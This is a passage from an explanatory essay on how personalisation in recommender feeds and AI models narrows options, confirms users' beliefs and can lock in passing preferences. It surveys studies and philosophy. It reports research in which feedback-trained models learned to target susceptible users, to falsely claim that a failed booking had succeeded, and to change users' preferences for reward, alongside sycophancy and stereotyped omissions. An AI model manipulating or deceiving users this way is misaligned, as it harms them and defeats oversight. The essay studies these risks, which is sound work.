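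Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. Someone who had tired of cooking and then returned to it would want the feed to follow her, but someone trying to give up betting would not. For the person giving up betting, "Not Interested" expresses a considered preference, while watching a betting video on a bad evening expresses a momentary one. Accounts that had used the button relapsed less than half as often as those that had skipped, so TikTok seems to give the explicit signal lasting weight, but in a third of the runs the new viewing still outweighed it.

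The experiment doesn't show that TikTok had retained the old interest. To show that, we would need to know whether the topic returned faster than it would have grown in a new account that started watching it on the same day.

### The feed that chose cooking

A feed can narrow by dropping all but one of a person's interests. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, set up some accounts to show interest in both cooking and one contested topic: climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or American politics. The accounts were used on TikTok's website for about an hour a day over 15 days to watch, like and bookmark every video that matched either interest. Matching videos quickly rose to about 70% of the feed, but almost all of them were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the contested topic after the third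 day did little to change this.

Other accounts started with only a contested topic, though they also watched any cooking videos that came up. Over the 15 days, the eight accounts that started with American politics received 5,117 videos about it. The equivalent totals were 735 for the flat earth, 126 for vaccines and 6 for climate change. On the politics accounts, politics became the main subject within about a day and stayed that way, alongside a steady supply of cooking videos. On the others, cooking eventually became the main subject.

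A person who cares about both recipes and the climate would lose one of those interests from her feed, even if she watched everything it offered on both. This differs from the slide into extremism that critics of these systems usually fear. It may happen partly because TikTok deliberately holds back subjects that attract misinformation, and partly because cooking is very popular.

Accounts that watched one side of American politics mostly got more of that side, with no steady drift towards either. Four other accounts watched both sides equally. On average, roughly 85% of the political videos they received came from opponents of right-wing politics at the start of nine days, and 90% at the end. Pecher and colleagues warn that news events at the time could explain this, and four accounts are too few for a firm conclusion.

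### How long an audit stays true

These figures may not stay accurate for long. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat audits that other teams had published a few years earlier. One team had left essential parts out of its published code, another's code was no longer available, and TikTok had changed its website. TikTok also banned 20 of their accounts during and after the new audit.

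The results had changed too. Two accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were about 35% similar in one of the original audits, but only 10% similar in the new one. The earlier audits had found that following a creator affected the feed most, while the new one found that watching did. But when the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, as they were for ordinary accounts that used only the website. Following may therefore have lost its influence only because TikTok didn't register most of the follows.

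The apparent effect of an account's country depended on how Mosnar and colleagues measured similarity. Country seemed to make a very large difference when they compared feeds by the exact proportion of hashtags they shared, but much of that difference disappeared when they counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided the problem of missing likes by using the app and relying on watching, skipping and "Not Interested". Pecher's team used the website, so watching may have accounted for most of the personalisation in their audit. Both audits show that a feed can change greatly after a few dozen videos, but nobody should base decisions on their exact percentages a year from now.

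### Do narrower feeds change minds?

A narrow feed might not change a person's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments on YouTube recommendations with nearly 9,000 people. Slanted recommendations had little effect on political attitudes. These experiments are much better evidence about people than any audit with automated accounts, and they count against the claim that a few sessions in a filter bubble will radicalise an ordinary viewer.

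A short experiment can't rule out a slow feedback loop. In the worked example, the first ten stories raised one user's chance of clicking from 77% to 82%, a change that an experiment could easily miss, and the next twenty raised it to 99%. But a short experiment would also find almost nothing if there were no loop, so its result doesn't support the claim of slow polarisation. Evidence for that claim has to come from longer studies.

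A narrow selection might also affect things other than political attitudes. A viewer may keep all her opinions but never learn that a training scheme in her town is free. Missing this kind of information matters more for assistants, because people ask them what their options are.

### Options that an assistant leaves out

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured this narrowing in 13 models. They combined 50 varied users with 100 open-ended requests for advice, such as how to earn a side income. For each request, they pooled the options from the answers for all the users, about 20 in total, and marked which would be useful to each user. They then measured what share of the useful options a model's answers to that user included. In one example, 13 options would have been useful to everyone, but Gemini 2.5 Flash offered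 six of them to one user and three to another.

Without any information about the user, the models included an average of 81% of the useful options. They included 55% when given memories of past conversations, 43% when given a profile, and 40% when given both. The researchers report the drop from 81% to 40% as an "average degradation of 41.7%", which is in percentage points. With both, the models left out about half of the useful options they would otherwise have mentioned.

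The memories concerned related subjects but contained nothing that helped answer the question. The profiles recorded circumstances such as age, gender, job, income and health, along with the user's emotional state and a stated preference. So the models were mostly drawing conclusions about the user from a description that would fit many people, rather than from a long record of the user's choices. In Bayesian terms, they replaced a broad prior with a much narrower one before the user had given any evidence about the question at hand.

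The models' omissions followed stereotypes. When users asked about extra income, the models steered those aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts and freelance photography. They were less likely to suggest better-paid work, such as consulting, to people in poor health. A teenage musician received 13% as many options as someone with no profile.

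Shorter lists have a reasonable defence, since a good adviser doesn't recite 20 options, and six well-explained ones may serve a user better than a bare list of 13. Counting only options that suit the user partly answers this objection, but the measure doesn't reflect how good each of those options is or how well it is explained. The defence is weaker for the stereotypes, because a woman who asks about side incomes hasn't said that she prefers crafts to consulting.

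The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. A model identified the useful options, and human checkers agreed with it about 84% of the time. In the researchers' own statistical analysis of 800 sampled answers, a profile had a much smaller effect, about 5.5 points if they scored the share from 0 to 1. When the researchers asked five of the models to consider first whether they needed the personal information, this recovered only 6 to 14 points.

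Personal information narrowed viewpoints as well as options. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, about 95% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite side. Two founders with opposite views on outside investors could therefore ask the same question and each get an argument for what she already thought.

### Examples that always fit

The founder may then become more certain, even if nothing the assistant tells her is false. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could happen to a perfectly rational user. The user mentions a hypothesis to the assistant, which responds with examples she would expect to see if she were right. She takes them for a fair sample of the world and becomes more confident in her hypothesis.

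Suppose many founders each start out 60% confident that their customers care most about price and 40% confident that they care most about quality. A review mentions price 75% of the time if customers care most about price, and 25% of the time if they care most about quality. 60% of the founders tell their assistants that price seems to be the issue, and 40% say quality. If the assistants pick reviews to match, a founder who said price will typically see seven or eight out of ten that mention it. On average, five more reviews mention price than don't, which by Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by 3⁵ = 243 and raises her belief from 60% to about 99.7%. A founder who said quality becomes almost as sure about quality.

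The founders' average belief hasn't changed. About 60% of them are now certain of one answer and 40% of the other, the same split as in the evidence before they asked. Each feels she has learned a great deal about her customers, though she has learned nothing. Here the user's posterior collapses, rather than the assistant's, because the founder uses a wrong likelihood that doesn't account for how the assistant chose the reviews.

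To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot showed three numbers, 2, 4 and 6, and the player had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, players gave a guess and said how sure they were before the chatbot showed them another set of numbers that fit the rule.

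| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm every guess. Players who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often, and most of those who failed realised that they didn't know it. Deliberately contradicting the guess helped less than showing random numbers, perhaps because a set such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "up by two" but still suggests numbers that rise in equal steps. Whether the chatbot confirmed or contradicted the guess made a very clear difference to players' confidence, but the difference in how often they found the rule was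 too small to be statistically reliable.

A five-minute puzzle is very different from a business decision, and players had no stake in their first guess. Players who saw random numbers were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, which may have distorted the comparison somewhat. But the puzzle covers a case that most tests of sycophancy miss, because the chatbot never had to agree with a false statement and every set of numbers it showed could be a true example of the rule. A founder's assistant could similarly reinforce the founder's view using only genuine customer reviews.

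### Can an assistant harden old opinions?

Opinions that people already hold seem harder to strengthen. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes personalised conversations in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken a person's view on issues such as housing and immigration. People became less confident for up to 21 days when the model argued against them, but the study found no sign that agreement made them more confident. Someone who has held a view on immigration for years has probably already heard most of the arguments for it, unlike a player with a new guess about three numbers.

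Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested deliberate persuasion by seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The question for a personal assistant is whether a slight slant over months of ordinary use has a similar effect.

Neither study tested that. Both also dealt with political issues, whereas people often ask an assistant about things they have no opinion on yet.

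Practical questions are often of that kind. Suppose the founder asks how to earn money until her business pays, and her assistant leaves out consulting because her profile mentions an illness. Her opinions won't change, but she may never consider the work that would have paid best.

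## Can early adaptation lock in a passing preference?

Suppose the founder recovers from her illness a few months later. Consulting would now suit her, but her assistant might still leave it out of its suggestions for any of three reasons. It may not notice that her situation has changed, even though she has mentioned going back to the gym. It may never suggest consulting, so she never gets the chance to say she would like it. Or its training may have rewarded it for keeping her happy with the suggestions she already gets. The evidence for these three routes to lock-in varies a lot in quality.

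### When the assistant doesn't notice

People rarely announce that a preference has lapsed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, tested whether 25 models could infer such changes from events in a user's life. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 fictional users. Sometimes a life event changed some of a user's preferences, and the user mentioned the event but not the new preferences. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. The models had to pick the most suitable of five replies, and when a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies suited the old preference.

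The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Scores were low partly because the test included only questions that five models got wrong without the history. When the models made mistakes, they chose the outdated reply 29% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if mistakes were spread evenly. All 25 models were above 25%. The models were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't. These differences are consistent but small, and the models' bigger problem was working out what the user wanted at all. In a version with shorter histories, where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the models chose the outdated reply in 48% of their mistakes.

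The new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories, and the models' accuracy didn't follow the counts. Their errors therefore don't seem to come from old statements outnumbering new ones, as they would in a reasoner that never forgets. The length of the history wasn't the main obstacle either, since GPT-6 Astra was right 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58% when given only the relevant conversations, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively.

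Better retrieval doesn't solve this. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event 18.5% of the time, less often than a random draw (22.1%), because a user talking about a new job doesn't mention how they like to discuss philosophy. The researchers also told the two newer models to take notes and record changed preferences, but both did worse when answering from their notes than when rereading the conversations.

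An assistant shouldn't assume that every life event changes a user's preferences, though. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, each person rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. Between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale in only 17.5% of 470 such events. When the founder mentions a new job, the assistant's old guesses are therefore still mostly right. It should keep those guesses but become less sure of them, so that her next signal counts for more.

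Models can drop an old preference quickly if the user's reactions reveal the new one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned from simulated users' responses to its answers. After 250 interactions, the researchers flipped the user's preference, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. But those users had something to react to in every answer, while the founder can't react to an option that the assistant has left out.

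### When the user never sees the alternative

Suppose the assistant assigns a 10% probability to the founder wanting consulting work if it were offered, so it leaves consulting out of its suggestions. She then chooses from ten lists of other ways to earn money. She would have made the same choices whether or not she wanted to consult, so each choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 10%. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner couldn't learn whether she wants to consult by watching her make more choices like these.

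An assistant that forgets what it left out will do worse. If it treats each choice of other work as weak evidence against consulting, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, then ten choices lower its probability that she wants to consult from 10% to about 1%, even though it has learned nothing about her.

The founder's own preferences may shift too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that shrink to fit the available options. The title comes from Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Elster distinguished the fox, who doesn't know what has happened to him, from someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with what she has. After a year of lists that leave out consulting, the founder might sincerely say, "I'm not really the consulting type".

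Elster objects to how such a preference forms, so his objection holds even if the user states the preference sincerely and repeatedly. A signal therefore deserves little weight as evidence about options that the user didn't have, or didn't know she had, when she gave it. If she still turns down consulting after the assistant has offered and explained it, her refusal deserves much more weight.

An assistant that narrows what a user wants can look very successful by the usual measures. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge systems only by how well they satisfy expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they come to want.

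### Alice and Bob

A system may even earn more reward by changing a user's preferences than by serving them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their first example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

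It is unclear which of Alice's requests the assistant should follow, and the problem gets worse if the assistant can influence her. Suppose it has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, she eats badly, and she is truly satisfied. She now approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her before.

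Theorists usually describe a system that learns from rewards with a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward function with a family of them, one for each *cognitive state* θ the person might be in. Her cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's actions can now change the person as well as the world:

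probability of (next state, next θ), given (state, θ, action)

This is called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. If one policy is best under every set of preferences θ that the user could come to have, the assistant should follow it. Otherwise the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to decide which θ to use when scoring policies.

Their simplest ambiguous case concerns Bob. At each step, which we can call a day, a system either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. The ordinary Bob scores a day of conspiracies at −100. One such day turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next at +100. A day of being left alone turns him back. If being left alone always scores 0, the totals over ten days are:

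| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 0 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

The first row represents a system that maximises current satisfaction. It loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so it breaks even on the second day and is ahead from the third. In general, if a system loses c once by changing a person and then gains g a day, it comes out ahead when more than c/g days remain after the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a broader version for cases with one permanent change of preferences. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than any policy could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. This can happen to Bob even if no one wants him to believe in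 conspiracies, because he is easier to please once he does.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences seems safer only because he started out as his ordinary self. If the system had learned his preferences during a passing enthusiasm for conspiracies, it would show him conspiracies every day from then on. If he returned to his ordinary self, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist against his current wishes. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, since by then he would be asking for more conspiracies. An assistant that treated a user's first signals as its permanent target would have the same problem.

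We can't tell from the scores alone which influence is bad. If we replaced the conspiracies with physiotherapy exercises that Bob hates at first and is later glad to do, the scores could be identical, yet most people would want the system to encourage him.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give such a system, and found a serious weakness in each.

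| Objective | What the system aims for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, as judged at that moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The whole history, as judged by the person at the end | It does so even if it runs for a single day |
| Initial reward | The whole history, as judged by the person at the start | It can lock in a preference the person would have outgrown |
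| Natural shifts reward | The history, as judged by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping the person develop better ones, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current satisfaction, using only actions that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | It favours clickbait, and it can't plan |
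| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose them, and serving them may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies, as with Bob |

ParetoUD stands for "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable". If several policies pass its test, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off.

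Some of these objectives try to remove the incentive to influence people by ignoring later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show how this can fail with the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to. The assistant has changed his preferences and made him unhappy just by following his original ones.

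Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that plans only two days ahead gains nothing by changing Bob. But a short-sighted system will serve clickbait, because the damage to the user's trust comes later. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

Existing systems resemble several rows of the table. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks resembles real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward in one respect, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. An assistant that serves a stored profile resembles initial reward, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalisation for targeting the preferences inferred so far.

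Carroll and colleagues built these tiny examples to expose weaknesses, so the examples show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. The examples also depend on "doing nothing" being well defined, which is doubtful for an assistant that has to reply. But no objective works well in all of them, even with perfect knowledge of what Bob and Derek want at every moment, so better inference about users won't remove the need to decide which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

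### Training on approval

Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether language models would learn to exploit their users' reactions (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in.

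Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their temptations, it learned to recognise those users from what it could read about them. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The model had learned to personalise its responses in a way that treated momentary preferences as something to strengthen. In another setting, it learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed.

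The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

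The models were small, and language models played all the users. The susceptible users' descriptions also included hints that they were gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on the exact hint. These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but they don't show how any company's assistant behaves.

Later evidence came from a real assistant, GPT-4o. Rewarding responses that users gave a thumbs up probably helped make it sycophantic in April 2025, but the shift was general, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model singled out susceptible users.

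In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to hand over her value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. The most common severe risk was that of distorting a user's beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that the user had already acted against their values, often because they regretted it. Some users, for example, had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". When a conversation showed that the user had adopted a false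 belief, ratings were still above average. Users can mark down only the harms they notice, and they may not notice that an assistant has locked in one of their preferences.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick from up to 32 answers to each prompt, with prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. This barely changed how common disempowering replies were, so the model didn't favour them the way users seemed to, but it did little to prevent them either.

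This is the best evidence on approval in a deployed assistant, but it isn't evidence of lock-in. The analysis treats each conversation separately, so it can't show how a user's preferences change from one month to the next. Ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Beliefs that come back as confirmation

An assistant can also lock in a belief by repeating it back to the person who expressed it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind the flight experiment) models a group of people who each estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and tell an AI system their estimates. The system combines the estimates and reports the result back. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own estimate, so the next round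 counts that estimate again.

Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the system gives each person's reported belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group locks in a false estimate if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights of over 0.1 in each direction are enough for lock-in. With one user and an assistant that learns only from her, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one of them must trust the other's judgement more than its own. An assistant that defers heavily to its user would meet this condition if she trusted it nearly as much as herself. The model leaves out what the assistant knows from other sources and any fact-checking by the user, both of which work against lock-in.

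The researchers also looked for this loop in about 838,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After three updates to the models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that users' beliefs have become fixed.

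Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied a much more extreme group, 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots and who donated their chat logs. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. The user's messages had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than one reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The most persistent effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, with a half-life of about two and a half replies. On average, the accumulated effect of the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next reply would endorse a delusion.

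Most of these people probably came from a support group for users who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study can't show how common such loops are. The order of messages also can't prove that one caused another.

Other experiments found that assistants often change people's minds. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people switched to the AI's opposing position in 21% of cases. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), talking with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims, and their rate of agreement with it in conversation rose from about 21% to 28.5%. As people agree with an assistant more, their views will become more fixed if it mostly repeats them and less fixed if it doesn't.

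Nobody has shown that a deployed assistant's early guess about an ordinary user fixed her preferences for months. The evidence from deployed assistants consists of a company's explanation of one sycophantic update, ratings that favour some potentially harmful conversations, and chat logs from a small group of people with delusions. In tests, well-known models missed changes in preference that users didn't state, but language models wrote the users' conversations. Models that target susceptible users, and systems that have an incentive to change a user's preferences, exist only in experiments and in theory. Longer studies could find lock-in, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers still lack real-world benchmarks for personalisation over time.

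### How much say should an earlier self have?

An assistant that knew exactly what Alice wanted at every moment of her life would still have to decide how much her earlier wishes count today. Philosophers have discussed this question without reference to AI.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire was not conditional on his still having it later. He asks whether he has any reason to write poems now that he is older and no longer wants to. Carroll and colleagues adapted their poet from this case. The case is hard because the desire was unconditional, whereas many desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who plans to swim this evening, for example, usually means to swim if she still feels like it.

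Most of what people tell an assistant is conditional in this way. The founder's request to "be brutally honest" is no reason to be blunt once she has stopped wanting bluntness. The assistant should treat such an early signal only as evidence of what she wants now. Only an unconditional wish, such as Alice's request to refuse her future orders, could itself be a reason to act after the person has changed.

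L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone facing a choice such as having a first child can't know what it will be like for her, and that the experience may change what she values. If Paul is right, what a user says beforehand about life with a child is a very weak guide to what she will want afterwards, however firmly she says it.

Her approval afterwards can't settle the matter either. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for a test of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. The test is whether the person considers the nudge legitimate. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains that someone may approve of a nudge only because it led her into a transformative experience that changed her values. Bob's high score for conspiracies at the end of the ten days has the same problem.

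In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He proposes that the right choice is the one with the best weighted average across those selves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a burger is worth −10 to the Alice who made the rule, +6 to the hungry Alice of tonight, and −4 to the Alice of tomorrow. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is −0.2, so the assistant should refuse to order it. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 1.4, so the assistant should order it.

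On Pettigrew's view, an early signal can keep some, but not all, of the weight after the user has changed her mind. Unlike the weights in shrinkage or a Kalman filter, these don't depend on how informative a signal is, so the assistant could be certain of what Alice wanted in January and still give it only a fifth of the weight. The view was made for people choosing for themselves, and it is riskier when applied by an assistant that can influence which future self comes about. If future selves count, the assistant can raise the average by making one who is easy to please.

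### The older self as a trap

Any protection against passing wishes can hold a user to values she has outgrown. If the assistant refuses Alice's burgers forever, it has locked in what she wanted in January. Parfit's example shows how attractive and how troubling this can be. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he changes his mind and asks. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't release her from it.

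Alice's request for fast food is weaker evidence of a change of mind than the nobleman's, because hunger could also explain it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has changed her mind about her diet. If she has, she would ask for fast food on a hungry evening 90% of the time. If she hasn't, she would still ask 60% of the time, because temptation is why she made the rule. Her request then raises the probability that she has changed her mind only from 10% to 14%. Suppose instead that she deletes the rule on a calm Sunday morning, which she would do 30% of the time if she had changed her mind and 2% of the time if she hadn't. The probability then rises from 10% to 63%.

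The reason for a change matters as well as its timing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, argues that an AI system should follow only some of these changes. A later judgement should count if it reflects better-formed preferences, but perhaps not if the person made it without considering all the information. If Alice says her doctor has told her that the diet is no longer necessary, the assistant should drop the rule at once, even if she is hungry when she says it.

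But a 14% probability of a real change doesn't give the assistant a general right to overrule Alice. It can refuse her this evening because she asked it to, provided that she can cancel the rule in the morning. Most users never ask it to refuse anything, and for them a reminder is enough.

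## How can an assistant respond at once and keep its guess open?

An assistant can remind a user of an earlier wish only if its record of that wish is still accurate months later. A note reading "Prefers brutal honesty" omits which document the founder meant and when she asked. Answering her tonight is easy because blunt criticism suits every reading of her message. It is harder to decide whether to ask her anything, what to write down, and how to notice later that the note is out of date.

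### When is a question worth asking?

Decision theorists judge a question by its *value of information*, meaning how much better a decision will turn out, on average, with the answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, made this into a rule for assistants. The assistant estimates how well its best action would turn out now. For each question it could ask, it then imagines the possible answers, estimates how well its best action would turn out after each one, and averages these results by how likely the answers are:

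value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result now

It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the burden on the user. Otherwise it acts.

We can apply this to the decision whether to store "Prefers brutal honesty". In the earlier example, a wrong entry caused a loss of nine units and a missing one caused a loss of one unit, the effort of typing a sentence. When the assistant is 56% sure that the line is right, its best choice is not to store it, with an expected loss of 0.56 units. A perfectly reliable answer from the user would remove that loss, so it is worth 0.56 units. After three requests on separate days, the assistant is 92% sure and should store the line, with an expected loss of 8% of nine units, or about 0.7. The answer is now worth more, although the assistant is much surer of her preference. Its value peaks at 90%, the threshold for storing,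 where both choices are equally good, so an assistant that asked whenever it was closest to 50% would be asking at the wrong time.

A question isn't worth asking if no answer would change the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 56% chance that the user likes bluntness in general, and on the night before her bank meeting it considers asking "Should I always be this blunt?" She would say yes 95% of the time if she likes bluntness in general and 60% of the time if she doesn't. A yes would raise the probability to 67%, still too low for storing the preference, and a no would lower it to 14%. The assistant wouldn't store the preference either way, so it shouldn't ask.

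On an ordinary afternoon, she might say yes 95% of the time if she likes bluntness and 5% of the time if she doesn't. A yes would then raise the probability that she likes bluntness to 96%, which is enough to store the line. The question is worth about a third of a unit, probably more than the effort of tapping a button. If she would otherwise have to type her request twenty times, the question is worth about three units, because without it the assistant would store the line after one request and have a 44% chance of being wrong.

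Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, predicting flight choices and shopping from vague requests. The models supplied all the probabilities themselves. The researchers compared the rule with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives had been tuned separately for each condition. Just telling a model to ask when it needed to was less reliable.

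A more detailed test of Gemini on a mixture of animal guesses and diagnoses shows where the rule fails.

| Cost of each question | Score of the best tuned alternative | Score of the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the rule still produced questions. With accurate probabilities, the rule would never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

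The penalties for asking questions are also the weakest part of the method, because Dong and colleagues chose them instead of measuring them with people. They gave every question the same penalty, though the tenth question of the day surely annoys a user more than the first. The objection that questions annoy people is therefore serious, and including annoyance in the formula answers it only if the estimate is right.

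An assistant can reduce the burden by replying first and asking afterwards, so that the founder can ignore the question and still get her review. It should treat her silence as no answer rather than as a yes. If she tells it to stop asking, it should respect that preference and rely on her corrections from then on.

### Why asking can make the answer worse

Many models have been poor at asking users what they prefer. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PREFDISCO*, tested 21 models, the newest from 2025, on ten sets of questions about subjects such as maths, medicine and social situations. Simulated users had hidden preferences about how answers should be explained, for example with little jargon or a lot of reassurance. Each model answered once knowing nothing about the user, once after a chance to ask up to five questions, and once with a full list of the user's preferences. The researchers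 scaled the results so that 0 meant an answer fit the user's preferences only as well as the uninformed one, and 100 meant it fit as well as the fully informed one.

The score was below zero in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task, meaning that asking produced an answer that suited the user less than a generic one. The best combination scored 40. The models asked only 1.48 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. Li and colleagues suggest that models over-corrected, changing parts of the answer that were already acceptable. For example, an assistant that learns the founder dislikes jargon might also remove the figures she needs.

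Asking more questions doesn't always help, though. When the researchers made models ask a fixed number, the models' answers suited users better on social questions but worse on maths and science questions.

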